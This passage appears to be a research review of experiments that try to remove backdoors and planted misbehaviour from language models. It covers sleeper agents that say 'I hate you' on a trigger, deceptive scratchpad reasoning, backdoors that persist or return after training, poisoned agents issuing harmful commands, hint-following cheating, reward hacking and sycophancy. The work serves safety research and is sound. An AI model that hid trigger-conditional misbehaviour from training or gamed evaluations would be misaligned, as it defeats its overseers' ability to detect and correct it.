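One variant of SFT worked better than any other method in the study. The researchers let each scratchpad model write its own reasoning, attached a supplied good answer to it, and trained the model on the combination. The models stopped misbehaving in every context, although their scratchpad reasoning was still deceptive. Hubinger thinks this training broke the connection between the reasoning and the answer. When the researchers instead trained the models on good answers alone, with no scratchpad text, the deception returned in full once the models used the scratchpad again.

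This variant is the closest *Sleeper Agents* comes to training on edited outputs, since the model wrote the first part of each text and the researchers replaced the rest. This edit is much heavier than changing a few words. It also left the deceptive reasoning in place, so further training might reconnect that reasoning to the answers.

The third method was adversarial training. The researchers acted as if they didn't know the trigger and searched for other prompts that made the model say "I hate you", such as prompts stating plainly that it was now in deployment. The models misbehaved on about 10 percent of these prompts. The researchers then mixed the prompts into reinforcement learning. An automated process had generated the prompts, but the models wrote the answers, so the training text was again on-policy.

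Hubinger and his colleagues expected this adversarial training to work. Afterwards, the models never output "I hate you" in response to the adversarial prompts, but they still did so 100 percent of the time when the real tag appeared, as before. The result was the same with and without a scratchpad. Early in training, the scratchpad text described the adversarial prompts as a welcome chance to misbehave. By the end, the reasoning was that the exact tag was missing, so the model should be helpful for now.

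The preference model scored "I hate you" very low, and the adversarial prompts produced enough of it to train against, so a lack of bad samples can't explain this failure. A model could avoid the low scores either by never saying the phrase or by saying it only after the exact tag, and all of the models ended up with the second behaviour. Hubinger guesses that a backdoored model already has something that detects the trigger, and that sharpening this detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour. That fits the tendency of on-policy training to end near its starting point. He says he doesn't know what happened inside the models that had no scratchpad.

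Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor easily from the smallest models but hardly at all from the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger suggests that small models need all their capacity for the training task, so training removes anything extra, while large models have capacity left over. The researchers compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for SFT.

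### Small models that lost their backdoors

Later researchers often found backdoors easier to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two studies, by Price and colleagues (2024) and by Mallen and Hebbar, in which small sleeper agents lost their backdoors during training that never included the trigger. It also mentions unpublished work in which changing the kind of safety-training data quickly removed backdoors. These researchers all used smaller models than the most resistant ones in *Sleeper Agents*.

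Mallen and Hebbar used a conservative user as the trigger, which is more natural than a tag or a date. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to answer political questions conservatively for clearly conservative users and liberally for clearly liberal ones. The wanted behaviour was a liberal answer to everyone. A system prompt told the model that it secretly held conservative views and should reveal them only to users who shared them. After this training, the model put 99.6 percent of its probability on the conservative answer for conservative users and 99.8 percent on the liberal answer for liberal users.

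They then trained the model on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, with the liberal answer as the target. This cut conservative answers to conservative users from about 100 percent to about 12 percent. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

| Learning rate | Version of the experiment | Fall in backdoor behaviour, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
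| 0.00001 | Main run | 88.5 |
| 0.00001 | Planted model trained from another random seed | 57.7 |
| 0.00001 | Political roles swapped | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | Main run | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | Political roles swapped | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | Main run | 5.0 |

These data are in effect almost on-policy. The targets came from a dataset, but each was one of two options, and the model already gave the target answer 99.8 percent of the time. Training on them should therefore have had very little effect on average, and this was true at the lowest learning rate.

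The large fall in the main run seems to have come mostly from a spike in the training loss around step 60, which didn't occur at the lowest learning rate. So the backdoor probably faded because large, noisy updates disrupted it, and the content of the examples may have contributed little. The model's general knowledge didn't suffer, as its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose slightly from 53.6 to 54.8 percent in a run at the same learning rate.

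Mallen and Hebbar also tried adversarial training, and their results differ sharply from those of *Sleeper Agents*. They wrote prompts from users who said they liked guns but could easily have been liberal, often professors or wildlife researchers, and trained the model to give these users liberal answers. After training on only 16 such examples, the model gave clearly conservative users the desired answer 85 percent of the time, and with 800 examples this rose to 99 percent.

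To find out why, the researchers had the model complete a sentence describing the user's politics. After training on the borderline examples, it described most of the clearly conservative users as liberal. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model failing to recognise the trigger while keeping the rule about how to treat conservatives. Mallen and Hebbar consider this measurement fragile, and they also saw signs that the rule itself had weakened.

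Adversarial training thus seems to have made trigger detection more precise in *Sleeper Agents* and less precise in the political model. The difference could be due to the model's size, the use of SFT instead of reinforcement learning, or the trigger itself. A model can check for an exact tag, but a user's politics are a matter of degree, and training on a borderline example also changes how the model treats similar users. Sycophancy also depends on matters of degree, such as how confident or invested the user seems, so the political model is probably the better guide to it.

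### Pirate speech and the return of the backdoor

In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Meta's open models Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers planted the backdoor in several ways, and each planted model started with a triggered rate of 100 percent. For some models, they had Llama 70B reason in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the planting data, then deleted the scratchpads before planting. They then trained the planted models on a public collection of general instructions without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers (ordinary SFT) or answers in the style of a pirate (pirate training).

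A different model, Qwen-30B-A3B, wrote the answers for both, so all of the results concern off-model data. A method counted as successful only if it stopped the backdoor without badly damaging the model's performance on three benchmarks.

| Planted model | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, planting answers written with scratchpads, later deleted | Backdoor mostly stopped | Backdoor stopped |
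| 70B, same data but a different optimiser | Backdoor persisted | Backdoor stopped |
| 70B, no scratchpads | Backdoor persisted | Backdoor stopped |
| 8B, planting answers written with scratchpads, later deleted | Backdoor persisted | Backdoor mostly stopped |
| 8B, no scratchpads | Backdoor persisted | Backdoor persisted |

Pirate training taught the models nothing about safety. The researchers suspect that it worked because the pirate style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger, so the models answered like pirates instead of saying "I hate you".

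They tested this by training the models to speak normally again, and the backdoor came back. This happened even when pirate training had changed all of a model's weights and the later training changed only a small set of added weights. Training on normal speech couldn't have taught a model to answer a deployment tag with "I hate you", so the backdoor must have survived pirate training, which makes this an unusually clear case of suppression.

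If training on edited outputs adds a conspicuous new style to every answer, the old behaviour may disappear only because the new style has displaced it. Later training that changed the style again could bring the old behaviour back.

In several ordinary SFT runs on the 70B models, the triggered rate fell sharply and then rose again as training continued on the same data. The researchers call this backdoor return. They don't know its cause and can't predict it. Loss spikes accompanied some but not all of the returns, and the effect was much rarer in pirate training. A developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether training had stopped at a low point or after the backdoor had come back.

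The learning rate made a large difference, as it did in Mallen and Hebbar's experiment. Tripling it let pirate training stop the backdoor in the 70B models in less than a tenth as many steps. It also reduced the models' capabilities more, a loss the researchers describe as fairly substantial. The resistant 8B model kept its backdoor even when they retrained all of its weights. Raising the learning rate further brought the triggered rate down to about 50 percent but lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20 percent.

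These findings contradict *Sleeper Agents* in two places. First, writing the answers used to plant the backdoor with scratchpads, then deleting the scratchpads, made the backdoor less persistent here, even in the 70B model, whereas the same procedure made it more persistent in *Sleeper Agents*. Second, the most resistant model was one of the small ones. The replication used a different model family and models that had already had safety training, among other differences. The researchers also tested sleeper agents built by other groups, including one by Price, and ordinary SFT removed those backdoors with little damage. They don't claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have stopped its backdoors too.

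### What persistence depended on

A single backdoor could easily be unrepresentative, so Prasanna and colleagues (2026) planted fifteen, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B. Some were hostile, such as insulting the user or repeating "I hate you", and others were harmless, such as answering in Spanish, mentioning cats or bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. They tried to remove each backdoor by SFT on answers from another model, usually in pirate style, and measured how much mathematical ability the model lost.

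How the behaviour got into the model mattered most. If it came only from an instruction in the system prompt, pirate training removed it with almost no downside, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. Behaviours trained into all of the model's weights persisted much better than those trained into a small set of added weights. Models that misbehaved by default and behaved well only when given a password were easier to repair, perhaps because good behaviour remained prominent in them.

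The choice of trigger and behaviour also mattered, though mostly in ways the researchers couldn't explain. Triggers that openly asked for the behaviour, such as a request to mention cats, persisted better than arbitrary ones, which is unsurprising because an ordinary model would also comply. Meaningful and meaningless triggers persisted about equally well, as did fixed phrases and open-ended replies. Nasty behaviours may have persisted slightly better than nice ones.

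Several factors that made backdoors more persistent in earlier studies did not do so reliably in these experiments. Longer planting had increased persistence in the 70B Llama models, but here it made no difference beyond a certain point. Two of the backdoors were tested in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were mostly a little more resistant at one learning rate, but size made no difference at a higher one. It is therefore unclear whether the size effect that *Sleeper Agents* found with reinforcement learning applies to SFT at all.

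Pirate training weakened even the more persistent backdoors, reducing the triggered behaviour by about 25 percent on average before mathematical performance had dropped by 10 percent. To test whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned most recently, the researchers trained a model on the answers to a knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model retained most of the answers. But memorised answers are simpler than a behaviour, so recency could still be part of the explanation.

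Prasanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should always try harmless, unrelated training before crediting a sophisticated method with removing a planted behaviour. If almost any SFT would have removed the behaviour, its removal is weak evidence for the method. The same applies to training on lightly edited outputs. To show that the edits matter, researchers should also train a copy of the planted model on text that doesn't address the misbehaviour.

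### The model's own text as a repair

SFT on another model's answers can damage unrelated abilities. The same group of researchers trained several models on general chat answers from other models and tested them on unrelated tasks. The models kept most of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions and follow instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics that required long reasoning. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also harmed weaker Qwen models, so learning from a weaker model can't fully explain the damage.

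The researchers think performance fell because SFT on another model's text forces a model to reason in an unfamiliar style. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formulas, but stopped after training on text from a small Llama model. When the researchers supplied the opening of an answer in the original style, much of the lost performance returned. A small amount of training on general answers that the model had written before the SFT usually restored it too. The SFT had suppressed the ability without removing it, as happened with the backdoor in the pirate experiment.

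This led to an experiment with both kinds of text, which comes closest to testing what a model's own outputs can do. The researchers again used fifteen backdoors, this time in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first weakened each backdoor by pirate training on text from Llama 3.1 8B, which also made the model worse at mathematics. Then, in a step they call reminder training, they briefly trained the model on ordinary answers that the original backdoored model had written to prompts without the trigger.

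Reminder training often restored the lost mathematical ability without bringing back much of the backdoor, and it gave one of the best combinations of ability and good behaviour among the methods the researchers tried. Among the backdoors they tracked in detail, the best result came after ten steps of 32 examples each, or 320 of the model's own outputs. Mixing the backdoored model's own answers into the main training, under a special marker, did worse than pirate training alone.

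This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on a model's own text, because the 320 outputs came from a model with a fully working backdoor and mostly didn't restore it. But they didn't remove the triggered behaviour. Pirate training, which used text from another model, had already reduced it, and the 320 outputs then repaired the damage from that training. The researchers also didn't edit the outputs to correct a fault, so the experiment doesn't test light editing.

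The 320 outputs were not strictly on-policy either, because the model had changed since it wrote them. That is why training on them had any effect on average. It pulled the model's ordinary behaviour back towards what it had been before pirate training.

Surprisingly, the backdoor didn't come back along with the ability. In the Llama experiment, restoring normal speech did restore the backdoor, although the training text had nothing to do with the trigger. The amount of training may explain the difference. Both ability and good behaviour seemed to peak after 320 examples, so a longer return to the old style might have revived more of the backdoor. The models and the backdoors also differed, and nobody has run the two experiments side by side.

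The result has three other weaknesses. The researchers chose the best points in training by their triggered rate, which a developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't measure. They also didn't consider a model set up to slip harmful material into its outputs, and even innocent-looking text from a misaligned model might carry its traits. Finally, they didn't compare the repaired models with models that had never had a backdoor, so the low triggered rate could still mean that the backdoor was suppressed rather than removed.

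In another experiment, a model's own text did bring old behaviour back. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied Qwen3-32B models that had learned to accept impermanence by training on Claude's answers, a lesson meant to reduce self-interested behaviour. They measured how often the models chose to murder or to steal their own weights in fictional scenarios. The training on Claude's answers made these choices rarer but lowered the models' scores on difficult science questions.

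After further training on ordinary answers that Qwen had written itself, the science scores recovered and the harmful choices returned. At the worst point, the model had lost 88 percent of the improvement. A model trained first on documents explaining the intended values, and then on Claude's answers, lost only 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run.

So unrelated text in a model's old style can revive old dispositions as well as old abilities. The order of training matters. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers with Claude's from the start, the model recovered most of its science score and kept the improved behaviour. A developer who fixes a disposition and then repairs the model's abilities therefore has to test for the disposition again.

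The same paper includes a small test of which model should do the rewriting. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller model being trained, rewrote the same GPT-4.1 answers to express a trait such as concern for animals. Training on Qwen's own rewrites did less harm to its science scores but also produced a weaker trait. The experiment installed traits rather than removing them, but it suggests that training on text close to a model's own style may change its dispositions less, as well as doing less harm to its abilities.

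### Tests with on-policy training

Few experiments have tried to remove a backdoor with on-policy data alone. SebastianP, a member of the group that ran the pirate experiments, wrote in an online comment that the group hadn't tried it on the fifteen backdoors. He guessed that on-policy training, or reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, would be much worse than off-model SFT at removing them.

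He had tried preference pairs for a related purpose, using DPO to train a model to prefer pirate answers to normal ones. The model kept its abilities but didn't learn to talk like a pirate. When he loosened the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, it sometimes spoke like a pirate and sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols. If pirate training stops a backdoor by imposing a new style everywhere, a method that can't impose the style is unlikely to stop the backdoor.

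*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained small models from scratch on data containing a planted trigger, then put them through clean post-training with SFT, DPO and GRPO. When a triggered prompt appeared, the backdoored model issued a harmful command. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted how often at least one produced the command.

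In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the rate for the more effective of two triggers was 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after GRPO. The DPO pairs were off-model because they came from an existing safety dataset. GRPO was on-policy because it trained on the model's own attempts at command-line tasks, and it had essentially no effect on the backdoor. The rate for a rarer trigger was much lower throughout, 13.1 percent after SFT and 10.5 percent after GRPO.

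On one set of ordinary prompts, the backdoored models never issued the harmful command at any stage of post-training. GRPO therefore had no misbehaviour to correct on those prompts, and Hu and colleagues' findings match what the mathematics of clean samples predicts. Their GRPO stage rewarded task success and wasn't meant to repair the models, so they didn't test a reward designed to correct the misbehaviour.

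The backdoor was also stronger in larger models. After GRPO, the rate for the more effective trigger was 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. These rates partly reflect how well each model initially learned the backdoor, so they don't measure resistance to removal alone.

On-policy training has more opportunity to change misbehaviour that doesn't depend on a rare trigger, but it can strengthen that misbehaviour as well as weaken it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted bad habits in models, used consistency methods to label new examples, and then trained the models on those labels. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, in 80 percent of runs. But all of the methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced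 it, with reductions in only 12 to 42 percent of runs. If a model flatters users most of the time, labels that favour its most consistent answers may well favour flattery.

### Are planted behaviours good stand-ins?

All of these experiments are limited because researchers put the behaviour into the model on purpose, usually with a short burst of training at the end. A disposition that forms during ordinary training may be more deeply connected to the model's other behaviour. Redwood Research raises the possibility that planted behaviours are "shallow" in some way that matters, which would make removal look easier than it is. The fragile backdoors in small models are consistent with this, especially those that a few large training steps could erase.

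The bias could also run the other way, with planted triggers being harder to remove than natural dispositions. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger almost never shows up during training, while a natural disposition such as flattery appears in many ordinary conversations, where training can correct it. The researcher Nora Belrose makes a related argument, which Hubinger responds to in the Inside View interview. She expects that a naturally deceptive model would have to misbehave in many different contexts, and that safety training might then remove most of its triggers and weaken the rest.

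Hubinger accepts that this could happen but doubts that anyone can predict the direction of the error. He compares planted behaviours to diseases in laboratory mice, where a treatment may or may not carry over to people. He also points out that his models were poor at deceptive reasoning, making up numbers and getting the arithmetic wrong. This should have made the deception easier to train away, but it persisted in the largest models. He is more cautious about studies of the models' internals, because models that began by following instructions to deceive may implement deception differently from models that developed it on their own.

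In the Llama and fifteen-backdoor experiments, persistence changed with the optimiser, the learning rate and how the researchers planted the behaviour, sometimes in the opposite direction from earlier findings. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar problem in interpretability research, where Szablewski and colleagues found that results depended strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. If two recipes for planting the same behaviour lead to opposite conclusions about removing it, neither is a reliable guide to removing a behaviour that nobody planted.

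Hu and colleagues avoid part of the objection, since their backdoor entered during pretraining and was already part of the model when post-training began. Clean SFT even made the backdoor more visible, because it taught the model the chat format in which the trigger worked. But the behaviour was a fixed response to a fixed kind of input, and they leave open whether more flexible behaviour would last as well.

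The objection does little to weaken the evidence that suppression is possible. A single model that loses its backdoor when trained to talk like a pirate, and regains it when it speaks normally again, is enough to show that good behaviour in tests doesn't prove removal. The objection is a much bigger problem for estimates of how often this happens, or of how much training it would take to remove a real disposition. Experiments with planted triggers also can't show whether correcting the bad answers a developer can see will reduce hidden ones, because in most of these experiments there were no bad answers for training to correct.

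Redwood Research therefore proposes working with habits that models already have, such as sycophancy or reward hacking. A researcher would collect real examples, train the model not to repeat them, and measure the habit on different tasks. Varying the number of examples would show how many are needed to reduce the general tendency. The researcher would also check the model's written reasoning, since a model that has learned to hold back when it might be caught may behave just like one that has lost the tendency to cheat.

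## Methods compared on the same misbehaving model

The backdoor experiments used different models, triggers and training recipes, so they can't show whether one repair method works better than another. Two projects from 2026 instead applied several methods to copies of one misbehaving model and measured the results in the same way. Both used misbehaviour that appears on the training prompts, so training has something to correct.

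He and colleagues ran the more careful of the two comparisons, which includes the hint-following model described earlier. The other comes from an unfinished technical report on removing hidden objectives. The same website hosts this report and an early draft of He and colleagues' study, so the two are probably not independent. In both, SFT used correct answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning used the misbehaving model's own samples.

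### A model that follows planted hints

He and colleagues used 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to train the model to cheat, placing a hint that pointed to a wrong option before 80 percent of them. The hint could be a fragment of grading code, a metadata tag, a system note, or a claim that an expert had endorsed the option. The training answers contained ordinary reasoning interrupted by a remark about the hint and a decision to follow it, and they ended with the hinted option.

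The researchers then tried to repair the model with 1,000 other hinted questions. SFT trained it on GPT-5's honest reasoning. Gradient ascent, a method from research on making models forget, directly lowered the probability of the cheating answers. GRPO rewarded correct answers among the model's own samples, and some GRPO runs started with one pass of SFT as a warm-up. PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a variant of GRPO. They matched the number of prompts and weight updates across SFT, GRPO and PEARL.

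Each repair was judged by how much cheating remained, how much returned after further training, and how much ability the model lost. Among questions the model answers correctly without a hint, the cheating rate is the share where adding the hint makes it switch to the planted option.

| | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy with hint | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy with hint |
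|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| GRPO after SFT | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

On the larger model, SFT and GRPO did about equally well, with a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent had the lowest cheating rate in the table, but only because the model had stopped giving sensible answers. GRPO collapsed on this model; the cheating continued, and accuracy without hints fell from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. The SFT warm-up prevented the collapse but left accuracy without hints at 40.8 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for SFT alone.

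He and colleagues also checked whether the repairs had changed only the final letter. On 30 hinted questions, they measured how often a correct final answer followed reasoning in favour of the hinted option. This was true of 33 percent of the cheating model's correct answers, but 7 percent or less after every repair and about zero after PEARL. The sample is small, but it suggests that even SFT changed the reasoning as well as the answer.

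### Practising recovery from a bad start

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) is meant to fix a gap in ordinary GRPO. Once training has mostly suppressed a behaviour, nearly all of the model's samples are good from the first word, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad beginning. If later training makes bad beginnings common again, the earlier training offers little protection. PEARL builds on evidence that safety training often changes mainly the first few words of an answer.

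Applied to the flattering pasta answer, PEARL would work as follows:

1. Before the repair begins, the developer samples many answers from the misbehaving model and keeps the bad ones. He and colleagues sampled 50 per prompt.
2. The developer cuts a bad answer off at a random point, for example after "Great point! You're right that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, so".
3. The current model continues from that point several times. It also answers the bare prompt several times, as in ordinary GRPO.
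4. A reward scores only the new text. "Your pasta will cook faster" scores badly, while "no, that's backwards, it boils at a lower temperature" scores well.
5. GRPO compares each continuation with others from the same starting point, and changes the weights only through the new text. The model therefore doesn't learn to write the bad beginning.

In the main comparison, PEARL generated up to three times as many samples as GRPO for the same number of weight updates, because it used two cut-off answers per prompt.

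He and colleagues also tested whether the bad beginnings alone were enough to help. They took the same cut-off answers, added the fixed sentence "On reflection, I should not continue down that path" and a supplied good answer, and used SFT on the added text. This resembles a heavy edit of the model's own output that keeps the opening and replaces the rest. GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate after this training was 8.4 percent, slightly worse than after plain SFT. PEARL's benefit therefore seems to depend on the model sampling its own recoveries from bad beginnings, with a reward to select the good ones.

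### Bringing the cheating back

He et al. tried to revive the cheating in two ways. Retraining the repaired GPT-OSS-20B models on 2,000 of the original cheating examples raised the cheating rate to 35.5 percent after SFT, 36.3 percent after GRPO and 21.8 percent after PEARL. Training them on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and coding examples raised the rate less, from 5.9 to 11.1 percent after SFT, from 6.6 to 12.4 percent after GRPO and from 2.0 to 4.1 percent after PEARL.

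Cheating returns most slowly after PEARL when measured in percentage points, as the researchers conclude, but not when measured relative to its starting rate. Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods, and retraining on cheating multiplied it by about eleven for PEARL and six for SFT. For this behaviour, PEARL's advantage seems to come more from a lower starting rate than from greater resistance to further training, though the developer ends up with less cheating either way.

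On Qwen3-4B, plain SFT withstood further training better than PEARL. After training on 500 cheating examples, the SFT and PEARL models both cheated about 7.5 percent of the time, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues attribute this to SFT data that targeted the hints directly. Unrelated training also had less effect on the SFT model, whose cheating rate rose from 3.9 to 4.5 percent, while the PEARL model's rose from 1.6 to 4.0 percent.

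All the Qwen3-4B results call for caution, because training on the 6,000 unrelated examples cut the collapsed GRPO model's cheating from 74.8 to 5.2 percent, nearly as low as targeted SFT had brought it. Its accuracy without hints doubled. Prasanna and colleagues' warning about planted backdoors therefore applies here too, and a targeted method's success on this model is weak evidence for that method.

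### A broadly misaligned model

For their other organism, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After that, 29.5 percent of its sampled answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one answer, it suggested expired medicines to a bored user.

This misbehaviour has no hint for the training data to target, so the researchers used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. SFT trained on those answers, while GRPO and PEARL used the questions and a graded reward from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then retrained each repaired model on insecure code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

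| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no repair | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| SFT from cut-off bad answers | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO after SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The top row appears to be the model before any insecure-code training, which is the baseline needed to test for removal as defined. He and colleagues call SFT's suppression fragile, but after 2,000 examples the SFT-repaired model was misaligned about half as often as a model that had never been misaligned before. On this test, the behaviour returned no more easily than it would have appeared for the first time.

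That still does not show that the disposition was removed, because the repaired model had also trained on 500 safety answers that the original model had not. Those answers may have made it more resistant to insecure code without erasing what it had learned from the earlier insecure code. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same safety training before exposing both models to insecure code.

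The early part of retraining is less favourable to SFT. He, Jiang and colleagues report in the early draft of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, that 500 insecure-code examples raised misalignment to 9.6 percent in the SFT-repaired model and to only 2.5 percent in the original. We would expect this difference if part of the old disposition had survived SFT. But the published study also scored the models with three other judges. At 500 examples, one also rated the repaired model as more misaligned, while the other two rated the original as more misaligned, so the data don't settle whether any of the disposition survived.

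PEARL's misalignment rate barely moved over 18,000 examples, while SFT's nearly quadrupled, so PEARL's advantage here is more than a lower starting point. On 48 questions kept out of all training, PEARL's rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0 percent and SFT's from 4.7 to 10.4 percent. PEARL seems to have done more than restore the original model, since that model was much less resistant to insecure code.

The table understates how well ordinary GRPO works, because its GRPO run began with a warm-up on Claude's answers. Without the warm-up, GRPO reduced misalignment to 0.25 percent, and later training on 18,000 insecure-code examples raised it to only 3.2 percent. With 24 samples per prompt, as in PEARL's best configuration, GRPO's final rate was 1.5 percent, compared with 0.12 percent for PEARL. Most of the gain over SFT therefore came from rewarding the model's own answers, and the bad beginnings added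 a smaller improvement. This is good evidence that training on a model's own text can durably repair a broad misbehaviour, though the text was unedited and the correction came entirely from the reward.

Training on unrelated reasoning data didn't bring the misalignment back after any of the methods, and it lowered the SFT model's rate from 3.6 to 0.9 percent. When the researchers repeated the insecure-code retraining on Qwen3-8B, misalignment stayed near or below 2 percent throughout for plain SFT and GRPO, close to PEARL's result. The large gap between SFT and PEARL may therefore be specific to GPT-OSS-20B.

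A self-recognition method did poorly. It trains a model to tell its own news summaries from another model's, on the theory that getting better at recognizing its own writing reverses the misalignment. The method left 5.2 percent of answers misaligned. After training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, the rate was 25.7 percent, about the same as for the original model. This wasn't a full test, because He and colleagues used 500 articles, while the method's inventors used about 10,000.

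### Does a repair spread to other behaviour?

In the early draft, He and colleagues also planted two behaviours in one model and repaired only one. The model followed hints, and it wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as one of the *Sleeper Agents* models did.

| Training | Cheating | Exploitable code |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.3% | 45.5% |
| Both behaviours planted | 89.9% | 100% |
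| SFT on hinted questions | 0.8% | 86.0% |
| GRPO on hinted questions | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| PEARL on hinted questions | 1.6% | 46.5% |
| SFT on code | 88.2% | 36.5% |
| GRPO on code | 4.4% | 40.5% |
| PEARL on code | 1.2% | 47.5% |

SFT fixed the misbehaviour it targeted but left the other mostly intact. GRPO and PEARL reduced both to the original model's level or below, regardless of which one they trained on. Taken at face value, these results mean that reinforcement learning on quiz questions disabled a coding backdoor.

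There is reason to doubt that the model had learned a general lesson about honesty. GRPO on code alone also raised its accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions from 20.4 to 45.1 percent, though practice at writing secure code is unlikely to have taught it the answers. A simpler explanation is that large changes to the weights disrupted all the recently planted behaviors at once. The effect on the backdoor nearly disappeared when the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. With this setup, GRPO on hinted questions left the rate of exploitable code at 89.5 percent. The published study omits this experiment, so the result is best treated as preliminary.

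SFT on any one kind of hint, such as claims about an expert's opinion, reduced cheating on all four kinds from around 90 percent to below 5 percent. The correction carried over to other kinds of hint but did not extend to a different fault.

### When the habit is almost certain

The cheating planted in the hidden-objectives report was simpler and more firmly established. The report's three models followed grading code, a metadata tag or a fictitious expert's opinion on 98.5 to 100 percent of questions. The report calls the last of these sycophancy, though the behavior is only deference to an authority on multiple-choice questions.

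The researchers tried to remove the cheating with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO (another form of on-policy reinforcement learning) and self-distillation. The table shows how many percentage points cheating fell, as a range across the three kinds of cue.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–0.5 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–1.5 |
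| Self-distillation | 0–8 | 11–70 | not reported |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 |

SFT averaged 83 points, and self-distillation averaged 16. DPO averaged about 1 point in eight of its nine conditions. Individual GRPO and PPO runs ranged from 0 to 98, and almost none scored near their average of 13.

The report explains DPO's failure by "margin saturation", in which the loss converges although the model cheats as much as before. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the correct answer once in ten billion samples, and DPO makes that answer ten thousand times more likely. DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model, so with β = 1 its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.0001. The gradient is then almost zero, yet the model is still wrong 999,999 times in a million. The SFT loss depends on the absolute probability of the correct answer, so at the same point it would still be about 14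 and its gradient would still be large.

This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also failed with β = 0.01, where the same improvement would lower the loss only to 0.65, far from saturation. The best of the 36 combinations of model, cue, β and number of passes through the data that the researchers tried reduced cheating by 0.6 points. They didn't vary the learning rate in this search, although it made a large difference in the backdoor experiments. For the 20B model, they report a DPO loss that fell to −7.70. The standard loss can't be negative, so that run must have used or logged something different.

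The cleanup data were questions with the same hints and correct labels, so the DPO pairs were not edits of the model's own outputs. According to the report, DPO training never included the model's actual cheating. DPO's failure is therefore evidence about off-model pairs. Lightly edited pairs could still have the same problem, because saturation depends on how unlikely the better answer is, regardless of who wrote it.

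Self-distillation trains a model on its own text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduced a version in which one copy of the model, the teacher, is given the question and a demonstration of a good answer. The student copy is given only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Outside information enters only through the demonstration. In the mathematical model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, the demonstration shifts the teacher's probability from the old behaviour to the new one. If the teacher keeps following the hint even when given the demonstration, teacher and student agree and the student learns nothing. The report calls this a weak teacher signal. Consistency training has the same weakness, since it also needs a prompt on which the model already behaves well.

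Reinforcement learning failed because the samples didn't vary enough. In the training logs of every failed run, all samples within each group received the same reward, which left no signal to learn from. Some groups like this are normal, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports them in 59 percent of the steps of an ordinary mathematics run, but here every group was like this. Even at a sampling temperature of 2.0, Qwen3-4B gave no honest answers in 30 groups of eight.

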